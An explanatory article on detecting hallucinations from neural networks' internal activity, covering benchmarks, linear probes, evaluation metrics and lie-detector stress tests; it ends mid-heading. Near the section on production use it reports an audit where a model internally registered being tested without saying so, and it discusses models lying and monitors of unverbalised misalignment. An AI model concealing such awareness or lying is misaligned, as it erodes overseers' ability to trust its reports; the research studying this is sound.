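# Internal signals that separate perceived from confabulated content in neural networks

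## What it means for a network's output to be perceived, recalled or made up

Language models generate text one piece at a time, and vision-language models (VLMs) do the same from text and images. Some of what they write comes from the input, some comes from what they learned in training, and some has no basis in either. The finished text often reads the same in all these cases, so researchers have looked for differences in the numbers the networks compute as they produce each word. Most of this work is called hallucination detection. It overlaps with interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and with a branch of psychology in which researchers have long asked a similar question about human memory.

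Suppose a VLM describes a street scene and writes "a red car". The image may show a red car. Or the car may be too deep in shadow for its colour to be visible, and the model writes "red" because street descriptions in its training data often mention red cars. Researchers call what a model expects from text alone the language prior. Or the user may have forgotten to attach an image, and the model describes a red car anyway, an error known as a mirage.

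Text-only models have the same problem. A user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. If a document in the prompt gives the year as 1937, the model can copy it. Without the document, the model can recall 1937 from training. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls the copied kind in-context knowledge and the recalled kind parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the user asks instead about a footbridge that does not exist, the model may still answer "1937", a plausible year for a bridge. That date is confabulated content, because the model makes it up and presents it as if it came from the input or from knowledge.

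### Source, truth and confidence

Studies of hallucination often merge three properties of an output that can vary independently: source, truth and confidence. Source is where the content came from, and truth is whether it matches the facts. Confidence is how strongly the model commits to the content, which researchers measure from the probabilities the model gives its own words or by asking it for a rating.

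| What happens | Source | True? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image shows a red car and the model reads the colour from it | Image | Yes | High |
| The car is in shadow, the model writes "red" out of expectation, and the car happens to be red | Language prior | Yes | High |
| A document misprints the bridge's opening year as 1973 and the model repeats it | Document | No | High |
| The model recalls 1937 but adds that it is unsure | Training | Yes | Low |
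| The model repeats a common misconception from its training data | Training | No | High |
| The user attached no image and the model describes a red car | The model itself | No image to check against | High |

The answer about the car in shadow is a lucky guess. It agrees with the image but doesn't depend on it, and grounded content must do both. Nobody can tell this from the answer alone, but editing the image would show it. If the car were plainly blue, a model that reads the colour would write "blue", while a model that relies on expectation would still write "red". The misprinted document is the reverse case, where the answer is grounded but false. Whether that answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition, because the word is used both for false statements and for statements the input does not support. It counts if a researcher checks answers against an encyclopedia, but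 not if they check them against the document.

It is also hard to label what a model knows. Li and colleagues describe two ways of sorting questions into those a model can answer and those it cannot. SelfAware, a benchmark of 3,369 questions, uses the same labels for every model. It assumes that models know what is in Wikipedia, and its unknown questions, 31% of the total, include philosophical ones and ones on which science has no consensus. The Idk benchmark samples several answers per question from the model under test and labels the question known if enough of them are correct. SelfAware's assumption can fail, since a model does not retain everything it was trained on. Its unknown questions also include ones with no agreed answer, which differ from questions whose answer the model never learned, such as a person's birth date. Idk avoids both problems, but it labels a question "unknown"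 both when the model has no answer and when it gives the same wrong answer every time. A detector trained on either benchmark learns that benchmark's definition of "unknown".

### How often current models guess

The rate at which models answer anyway when they lack the answer varies enormously. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual-recall benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

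incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The formula excludes every question the model got right and gives the share of the rest that it answered wrongly when it could have declined. The test has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models take it without tools such as web search.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a guessing rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later OpenAI released two newer models, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Rates can also fall steeply between generations. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the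 previous version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of the whole test. For Claude Opus 5.5, this guessing rate was 50%. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 48, which implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore got more questions right than Carbon but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

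These figures measure only behaviour. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model invented it or learned a misconception, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge. The figures also don't show whether a network's internal activity differs when it guesses. A rate of 59% would be equally consistent with a network that has a clear internal signal of not knowing but answers anyway and with one that has no such signal.

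### Reality monitoring

Psychologists call the process of telling perceived content from internally generated content "reality monitoring", a concept that Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out in 1981. On their account, people infer a memory's origin from its qualities, because the memory has no label that gives its origin. Memories of perceived things tend to have more sensory detail than memories of imagined things, which tend to have more traces of the thinking that produced them. Psychologists have linked failures of this inference to hallucinations, delusions and confabulation.

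*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) applied the idea to six language models with a word-pair task adapted from human research. The experimenters supplied either both words of a pair or only the first, in which case the model came up with the second. The model then had to report whether the second word was its own or the experimenters'.

The analogy between people and networks partly holds, because in both the question is where content came from, regardless of whether it is true. Johnson and Raye's account predicts that perceived and imagined content leave different kinds of trace, and researchers can search for such traces far more directly in a network's activity than in a person's memory. Confidence is a poor guide to origin for both. When Ranjan and colleagues delayed the test until after a whole block of word pairs, the models' confidence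 ratings no longer predicted whether they had identified the source correctly. In an earlier study with similar materials, people were as certain of false attributions of imagined words as of correct attributions.

But a person in such an experiment has to rely on memory, while a model can often reread the transcript. When tested immediately, all six models identified their own words with 100% accuracy, which Ranjan and colleagues attribute to the words still being in the context. Related words cause false memories in people, because an associated word comes to mind so easily that it later feels like something seen. But in the models, a closer relation between the words made them slightly more likely to copy a supplied word correctly.

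Recalled facts fit the human scheme badly too. A date learned in training originally came from a document outside the model, but the model produces it internally when it answers and has no memory of reading it. Reality monitoring is also something a person does, whereas a researcher might find a difference in a network's activity between seen and invented cars that the network doesn't use in anything it writes.

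### What researchers read inside a network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then revises these lists one layer after another. The list for one token at one layer is its hidden state, or activation, and in a large model it holds thousands of numbers. A layer does not overwrite the list. It adds to it:

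new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output.

The running total is called the residual stream. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens. For each token, attention computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, which sum to 1. A model about to name the colour of a car might place 0.6 of its weight on the image and 0.4 on the words so far. Each layer has many attention heads, which run such computations in parallel. Anyone with access to the network can read the weights, but a large weight does not guarantee a large effect, because the information from that token may be slight or later layers may cancel it.

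A VLM cuts an image into patches, and a separate vision network converts each patch into an image token, a list of numbers in the same format as a word token. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 image tokens. The same layers then process image and word tokens together. When the model writes "red", it performs the same operations whether the decisive information came from the image or from patterns in language, and nothing in the design labels the word with its origin. Any difference must be in the values of the hidden states or in the attention weights.

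The output layer turns the last hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If "red" already scores highest at layer 20 of 32, that is some evidence of when the colour was determined. Training fits the output layer only to the final hidden states, so readings from early layers can be gibberish even where the information is present.

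A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as "hallucinated", from hidden states. Steering changes the hidden states themselves. The researcher picks a direction v, for example the average hidden state over grounded answers minus the average over confabulated ones, and replaces each hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction causally affects the output, which a probe alone cannot show. A large enough change in any direction will make the text incoherent, so careful researchers compare the effect of v with that of random directions of the same length.

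### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each answer a score, with a higher score meaning the answer is more likely hallucinated. The usual measure of how well the scores work is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hallucination. Suppose three hallucinations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four non-hallucinations score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucination at 0.9 outscores all four non-hallucinations, the one at 0.7 outscores three, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. The detector therefore orders 9 of the 12 possible pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores carry information, but hallucinations tend to get the lower ones.

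AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when hallucinations are rare. If there were ten sound answers at each of the four sound scores, there would be 40 sound answers and still three hallucinations. The AUROC would stay at 0.75, but a user who wanted to catch all three hallucinations would now get 20 false alarms. AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) reflects the added false alarms. It can be estimated by going down the ranking from the highest score, noting at each hallucination what share of the answers so far are hallucinations, and averaging those shares. With seven answers the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, for an AUPRC of about 0.76. With 43 answers they are 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, and the AUPRC drops to about 0.43. The guessing level for AUPRC is the share of hallucinations in the data, which falls here from 0.43 to 0.07, so two AUPRC figures are hard to compare unless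 that share is similar.

Neither measure tests calibration, which Li and colleagues define as a match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model that is right on 70% of questions and has 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Evaluating a proposed signal means finding out both whether a detector can use it to separate perceived from confabulated content on new examples and what the signal tracks. A high AUROC establishes only the first. For example, if a VLM tends to invent objects towards the end of long descriptions, a probe could score well by detecting how far into the text a word comes, even if it detects nothing about whether the object was in the image. To rule that out, a researcher can compare words at the same position, or remove the object from the picture,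 keep the words fixed, and check whether the probe's output changes.

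## Classifiers trained on a language model's hidden states

### Building a probe

To build a probe, a researcher first collects answers, either by having the model under study write them or by taking ready-made true and false answers from a benchmark. Each answer then needs a label, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for sound, which can come from a person, a reference answer or another model. Next, the researcher runs each text through the network and saves one hidden state, which means choosing a token and a layer. The last token of the answer is a common choice, because attention lets it draw on everything before it. For the layer, many researchers simply try them all. The fourth step is to fit

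p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe estimates the probability that an answer is hallucinated as p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid converts w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of −log p over the hallucinated answers and −log(1 − p) over the sound ones. The researcher then tests the probe on answers that were not used for fitting.

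That last step is essential because a hidden state often has about 4,000 numbers, while a study may have only a few hundred answers. With a weight for each number, a linear probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers usually also add a penalty for large weights, called regularisation, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first rises with the obscurity of the topic and is slightly higher if the answer is hallucinated, while the second rises with obscurity alone. Three sound answers have the hidden states (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and three hallucinated ones have (1.5, 1), (2.5, 2) and (3.5, 3). The first number alone orders only six of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67, because a sound answer on an obscure topic scores higher than a hallucinated one on a familiar topic.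 The second number alone is useless because it has the same values in both groups. A probe with w = (8, −8) and b = −2 cancels out obscurity by subtracting the second number from the first. For every sound answer w·h + b is −2, so p is 0.12, and for every hallucinated one it is 2, so p is 0.88. The AUROC is 1.0. A new answer at (3, 2.6) gives 24 − 20.8 − 2 = 1.2 and p = 0.77. With a threshold of 0.5 the probe would flag it, which would be a false alarm if the answer were sound.

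### How the method developed

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (2016), as a way to examine what each layer of a network represents. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used them to look for truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". If p is the probe's estimate that a text is true, the two estimates should add up to 1, so for each pair the method minimises

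[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The second term rules out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to both texts in a pair. The method doesn't need labels for which texts are true, but any other property that differs consistently within the pairs can satisfy the formula just as well.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on hidden states from statements labeled true or false. Later detectors used their method, SAPLMA, as a template.

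Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measured disagreement between a model's answers. The model answers the same question K times, and the EigenScore measures how widely the K hidden states are spread:

EigenScore = log det(XXᵀ/D + αI).

X holds the K hidden states with their average subtracted, D is the length of each state, and α is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. If a model answers 1937 every time someone asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, the hidden states lie close together and the score is low. Ten different years would give a high score.

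An older measure, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers that mean the same thing and computes −Σ q log q, where q is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that agree give 0, and groups of five, three and two give 1.03. Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run. The probe is somewhat less accurate than sampling, but it needs extra samples only during training and requires no fact-checking. Like INSIDE, it detects uncertainty, so it will tend to miss a misconception that the model repeats every time.

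Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal is concentrated in particular tokens, mainly those that contain the answer, such as "1937" in "The bridge opened in 1937 and drew large crowds". In some cases the hidden states indicated the right answer even though the model wrote a wrong one. Their probes carried over poorly to other datasets.

### Detecting invented names as a model writes

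Most of these studies used short answers, which are either right or wrong as a whole. A long answer usually contains both correct and invented parts, and a useful detector has to mark the invented ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for entities such as names, dates and citations. They gave models thousands of prompts that call for detailed factual answers, including questions about court cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and marked them as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated and gave every token the label of its entity.

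The detector's scores measure agreement with these labels, which contain many errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a second check, the researchers inserted 904 false details into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The probe has the same form as above. It sits 95% of the way through the network and computes a p for every token as the model writes. An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens. Training has to allow for entities that are only partly wrong, since the error in "born in 2002" may lie entirely in the final "02". The probe is therefore penalized for each wrongly scored token early in training, and later training emphasizes the highest-scoring token in each entity. The researchers also trained a stronger version with LoRA, which adds small trainable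 adjustments to the model's layers. Unlike a plain linear probe, LoRA can change what the model writes.

For Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the AUROC figures were:

| Test set | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
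| MATH (mathematical problems) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The researchers adapted semantic entropy for the long answers. The training data contained no medical prompts from HealthBench and no mathematics, so the probe learned something broader than a list of suspicious names. Still, at a threshold that flags 10% of correct entities, the linear probe catches 65% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. In a text with 100 entities, 20 of them hallucinated, it would catch 13 of the 20 and wrongly flag 8 of the 80 correct ones.

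Obeso and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on answers of one length work on answers of another. With Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of the specialised probes on short answers. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind the specialised probes on long text, however many training examples they had. This is a practical drawback because short trivia answers are much easier to label. It also means that a good score on trivia questions is weak evidence of how well a detector will perform on an essay or a medical consultation.

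In another experiment, they trained LoRA probes on five models and had each model process text that the others had written. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. When a model processes text that another model invented, its hidden states can't contain a trace of the inventing. They can reflect whether the text fits what the model learned in training, or whether it has the style of invented text. Most of the probes' performance therefore seems to come from properties of the text as the model represents it, and little of it requires a signal specific to making something up.

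### Who wrote the false answers

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports much higher figures for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all quantized (compressed) to 4 bits per weight to fit on a consumer graphics card. On four benchmarks of 400 items each, linear probes at the best layer reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000. Excluding the synthetic benchmark, the best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral. For Qwen they were 19 to 25 of 28, counting a non-linear probe as well, which is rather late to be called mid-layer.

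The false texts all came from outside the tested models. For TruthfulQA, people wrote wrong answers that imitate common human errors. In HaluEval-QA, GPT-style models produced the wrong answers, and FEVER consists of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. Aiersilan generated the synthetic set from lists of facts, for instance by completing "The capital of France is" with either Paris or Berlin. The network processed the question and the supplied answer together, and the probe used the hidden state at the last token. An AUROC of 0.904 on TruthfulQA thus means that a network's hidden states differ when it processes true and false answers, but it doesn't measure how well the probe would detect answers the network made up itself.

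Ready-made answers also make the task easier because the classes are evenly balanced, and right and wrong answers may differ in style if they come from different writers. A much cruder measure, how widely the last token spreads its attention in the first layer, reached 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval-QA. Aiersilan attributes this to attention settling on the relevant evidence when the supplied text supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, and attention can spread more widely in a longer text, so length or wording could partly explain the result.

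The perfect score on the synthetic set deserves even less weight. The set's source lists contain 78 facts, which would make 156 items if each fact had one true and one false statement. The set has 400 items, so facts must recur. The study split the items into training and test sets by class, with no stated rule to keep the same fact out of both. Each run also had only 80 test items, so picking the best of about 30 layers may slightly raise the reported figures.

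The same design is unfair to detectors that sample answers. INSIDE and two measures of agreement never exceeded 0.541, but they measured how much the model's own answers to a question varied, while the labels applied to answers that someone else had supplied. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and doesn't treat the result as evidence of a general weakness in those methods.

### One direction and its limits

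Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined the geometry behind such scores, also with supplied answers. They computed the difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀ between the average hidden states of the hallucinated answers (μ₁) and the factual ones (μ₀). Scoring answers by their position along δ, a single direction out of roughly 4,000, gave an average AUROC of 0.834 across three models and three datasets, compared with 0.952 for a full regularised probe.

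Lee and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the signal as overwhelmingly dominated by this one direction. The direction alone accounts for 74% of the full probe's margin over guessing, but it puts 17% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5% for the full probe. Their other main evidence is that the AUROC falls to 0.499 when they remove δ from the hidden states. This drop is almost automatic, because removing δ makes the two averages equal, and the best weights for a linear probe like this are then all zero. In the two-number example, removing δ, which is (0.5, 0), leaves only the second number and also gives an AUROC of 0.5, even though δ alone reached just 0.67 and the full probe was perfect.

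As in that example, much of the remaining signal comes from directions that carry no information by themselves but can cancel variation unrelated to hallucination. Linear discriminant analysis does this with the weights w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together within each class. With a stabilised estimate of Σ, it reached an AUROC of 0.920 and closed 73% of the gap between δ and the full probe. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed the AUROC by at most 0.002, so the case for simple probes is strong for data of this kind, even though δ alone is not enough.

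Some evidence also suggests that δ reflects more than style. Answer length alone reached at most 0.610. When Lee and colleagues pushed Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states further along δ, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA fell, and when they removed δ, it rose. But δ varies greatly between datasets. Its average cosine similarity between datasets was only about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories, it was 0.85. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that different types of hallucination have different directions. However, the two halves also share authors and a format, so the comparison can't show whether δ varies with the type of error or with how a dataset was written and formatted.

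Their most telling experiment is a small pilot with answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself, 447 factual and 370 hallucinated. The direction from the supplied answers scored 0.477 on these, no better than guessing. The pilot covered one model and one benchmark and tested only δ, so a full probe might have done better. It still suggests that high scores on ready-made answers poorly predict how well a method detects a model's own errors. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked well on text from other models, so the obstacle may lie more in how benchmark falsehoods differ from the errors models make when they write freely than in who wrote the text.

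### Signals before the answer begins

A probe can also use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Kossen and colleagues tried this with their semantic entropy probes, and Obeso and colleagues cite several other studies in which probes predicted hallucinations before or during generation. With an early prediction, a system could search the web or decline to answer before it produces a false statement.

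But a probe that runs before the model answers can only rate the question. If the model samples ten answers and gets six right, the probe assigns the same risk of error to all ten, and its most accurate estimate would be 40%. On a benchmark that pairs every question with one true and one false answer, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, however well it predicted the model's own errors. Its signal may reflect how obscure a topic is or whether the model has learned anything about a name, but it can't show where a particular statement came from because the model hasn't generated it yet.

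### Use in production

AI companies have begun to monitor the internal activity of deployed models, though their published aims go well beyond detecting false statements. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team turned towards safety work with nearer-term benefits, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team's stated target is misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

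*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such translation tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns a hidden state into a description, a second turns the description back into a hidden state, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's hidden states indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. This kind of monitor differs considerably from a probe for invented names, and its use in production isn't evidence that hallucination probes are ready for production.

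Obeso and colleagues tested their detector as a live filter on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. They stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token's score passed a threshold and substituted a reply such as "I don't know". Without the filter, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the attempted questions, but a meaningful cut in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers.

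## Whether these classifiers work on new tasks and improve on simple baselines

Most of the scores in the previous section measure how well a probe classifies new examples of the task it was trained on. A transfer test is stricter because researchers train the probe on one task, such as trivia questions, and test it on another, such as arithmetic. An AUROC near 0.5 means that nothing carried over, but researchers also need to compare the result with that of a probe trained on arithmetic. If the arithmetic probe reaches 0.85 and the trivia probe only 0.60, the hidden states do separate right from wrong sums, but the trivia probe missed much of the difference. If the arithmetic probe also reaches only 0.60, there was little signal to transfer.

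### Seven tasks and their directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) reports this test on seven datasets. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general factual questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD add a passage to read, BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP has simple arithmetic and GSM8K has harder word problems. The models wrote their own answers, which avoids the weakness of ready-made ones, and another language model checked them against a reference. Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA also worked on the other two. Probes transferred poorly to and from the biology and mathematics datasets, and performance dropped substantially for most other pairings. The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B, and two other small models behaved similarly.

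To explain the losses, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weights. The cosine similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of probes, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well. They also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that pushes most of the 3,584 weights to exactly zero. These performed as well as the ordinary probes, but most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the positions with non-zero weights.

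"Orthogonal" is too strong here. Two random directions in so large a space would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 would indicate something shared. The supports of sparse probes are also unreliable evidence, because when several numbers in a hidden state carry the same information, a probe may use any one of them.

The ordinary cosine has a further problem, which Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out. It counts every dimension equally, including those in which hidden states hardly vary. They replace it with

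cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Suppose a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the first number has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.0001, the new measure gives 0.995, because the two probes assign nearly the same scores to real data. Across pairs of datasets this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly built in. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores, and a probe whose scores closely match those of an accurate one must be accurate too. It does mean that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence for separate signals. The transfer losses that Azizian and colleagues measured stand regardless, since they don't depend on any cosine.

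### Detecting the task instead of the error

A detector can also score well on its own dataset for the wrong reason. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a set of answers that language models wrote from supplied material and that people checked for unsupported content. The tasks are question answering, summarisation and data-to-text writing (turning structured data into prose). In the test set, 82% of Llama-2 7B's data-to-text answers contained hallucinations, compared with about a third of its other answers.

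Dubanowska and colleagues therefore built a baseline classifier that ignores the answer and predicts a hallucination whenever the task is data-to-text. It flags 54% of the hallucinated answers and 12% of the others, for an AUROC of 0.71. SAPLMA scored 0.70, semantic entropy probes 0.71, and ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that uses attention, 0.73 to 0.75. Within the data-to-text task alone, one version of ReDeEP fell to 0.40. The data-to-text prompts use JSON, a distinctive format, and a linear probe could identify them from hidden states without error, so any trained detector could have used the task type as a shortcut.

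The detectors clearly failed to transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD, where they all scored between 0.48 and 0.55. But they had learned little that could transfer. Even on RAGTruth, a linear probe that scored 0.80 on the mixed tasks scored only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task.

### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes on negated statements, a much smaller change than switching tasks. They rebuilt the SAPLMA method on Meta's LLaMA-30B and trained the probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of training, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of such facts, for instance "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

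Negating a sentence reverses its truth but keeps its subject and nearly all its words. A probe that detects truth should therefore reverse its output and keep its accuracy of about 82%. A probe that instead detects whether words such as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would keep the same output and classify only about 18% of the negated sentences correctly. A probe that detects "true and contains no negation" would classify them all as false, which is correct for about half. The measured accuracy is between 18% and 50%, far below 82%.

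Alternatively, LLaMA-30B itself may have handled negation badly, in which case even a perfect probe would have found nothing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the probes' training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, failed more clearly, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect the word "not", giving ordinary sentences an average score of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04. Normalising the hidden states, the usual precaution against this, did not prevent it.

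Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no amount of labelling fully solves the problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and these tend to be statements that most people believe or that textbooks contain. On such data, a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would do just as well as one that detects truth.

### Personas and confounders

Lie detectors for language models use the same kind of probe, often trained on the same kind of statements. In a lie, unlike a hallucination, the model can produce the right answer but gives another. Lies are useful for testing because a researcher can first check that the model can produce the right answer.

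*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions. Three models answered questions both as a normal assistant and in one of 15 roles whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from *1984*. The dataset has 8,916 responses. The paper counts a response as a lie if it contradicts the assistant's usual answer, even when it fits the role, so a probe that tracks the flat-earther's beliefs fails.

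Most probes separated the two sets of answers well, but the instructions alone gave the label away, since every false answer came with a persona and no true one did. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona instructions. They also built three datasets in which a likely confounder points away from the truth:

- Likelihood: earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give another wrong one.
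- Persona belief: the instructions describe a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- Compliance: the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B and uses von Klinski and colleagues' names for the probes. A high AUROC here means that correct answers score as more truthful than false ones.

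| Probe and training material | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth: plain statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie: the same in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Zou RepE: orders to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE: orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
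| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay: characters with a motive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Cooney DYL: replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Cundy DolusChat: paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| MacDiarmid CP: yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD: yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
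| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The published probes did worst on compliance, where all but one scored far below 0.5. Those probes rated the wrong answer in the right brackets as the more truthful. The exception, Goldowsky-Dill SD, scored 0.96, but this hardly counts as a success. Its scores were reversed on persona belief and on the models' original answers, so 0.96 is what a reversed detector of compliance would produce.

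Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple true and false statements, their negations, and questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. They designed this material so that truth and compliance would not be correlated, so the perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising. The score of 0.98 under shared personas is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. But the list of confounders is probably incomplete, since on Gemma 4, a Google model, the Cooney probe scored almost perfectly on all three confounder tests but only 0.17 under shared personas.

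That probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), whose results were equally mixed. Across 31 models, four kinds of detector worked better on more capable models when the prompt induced the lie. But on 13 models trained to hold beliefs that their answers contradict, every detector based on hidden states or word probabilities did much worse.

### What hidden states add to the output

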